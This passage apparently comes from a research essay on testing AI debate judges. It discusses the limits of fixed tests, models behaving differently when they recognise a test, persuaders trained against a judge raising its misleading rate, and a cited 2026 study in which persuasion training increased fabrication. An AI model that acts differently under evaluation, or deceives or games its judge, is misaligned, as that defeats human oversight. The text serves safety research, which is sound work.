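These training methods reward a model for reaching the right answer and don't directly reward it for recognising sound reasoning. A model could therefore do well by recalling more facts or by picking up differences in style between true and false messages. Training might improve if it included matched arguments, arguments with missing steps, and bare assertions that are true as often as they are false, so that deferring to such assertions would earn nothing on average.

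### Where the tests run out

All of these tests need known answers, but debate is meant for questions that nobody can answer yet. A developer can test a judge on solved problems and hope that the results carry over to unsolved ones. This is riskier if the unsolved problems are harder, because the judge may handle arguments well only in subjects it already understands. A test is closer to real use if the judge lacks knowledge that the experimenters have. Giving a model a false belief through a prompt, as Carro and colleagues did, is a less reliable substitute.

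A model may also behave differently in a test. Public benchmark questions may have appeared in its training data, and repeated challenges in a fixed format may be easy to recognise. DuET-PD kept its checks out of the conversation partly to avoid signalling a test, but the model still received an unusual series of messages. A better test would mix cases with known answers into ordinary debates, with the same format and instructions, so that the judge has no obvious way to tell them apart.

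The hardest limit to overcome is that a fixed set of test arguments doesn't adapt to the judge. Suppose a judge rejects 99% of the unsound arguments in a test. A debater who makes eight unsound attempts at each of 1,000 problems would still persuade the judge about 80 times, and training would make arguments like those 80 more common. The judge's misleading rate could then rise substantially even if the judge didn't change.

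*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) found a related effect in models trained to change a listener's beliefs. When the reward depended only on how far the listener moved, misaligned behaviour such as fabrication increased substantially, because the reward didn't distinguish honest strategies from dishonest ones. Combining strategy guidance, a better starting model and a reward that accounted for honesty improved both behaviour and persuasiveness. But such a reward requires a person or system that can recognise dishonesty.

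A stricter test would therefore train a persuader against the judge and measure the misleading rate again. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes an existing training method that checks the listener's beliefs during the conversation and rewards the persuader for changing them, so the persuader can learn which messages worked. Testing a debate judge this way would also require an honest opponent trained equally hard, because without one the test would measure how the judge copes with consultancy rather than debate. Passing would show only that the judge can withstand debaters about as capable as those in the test.
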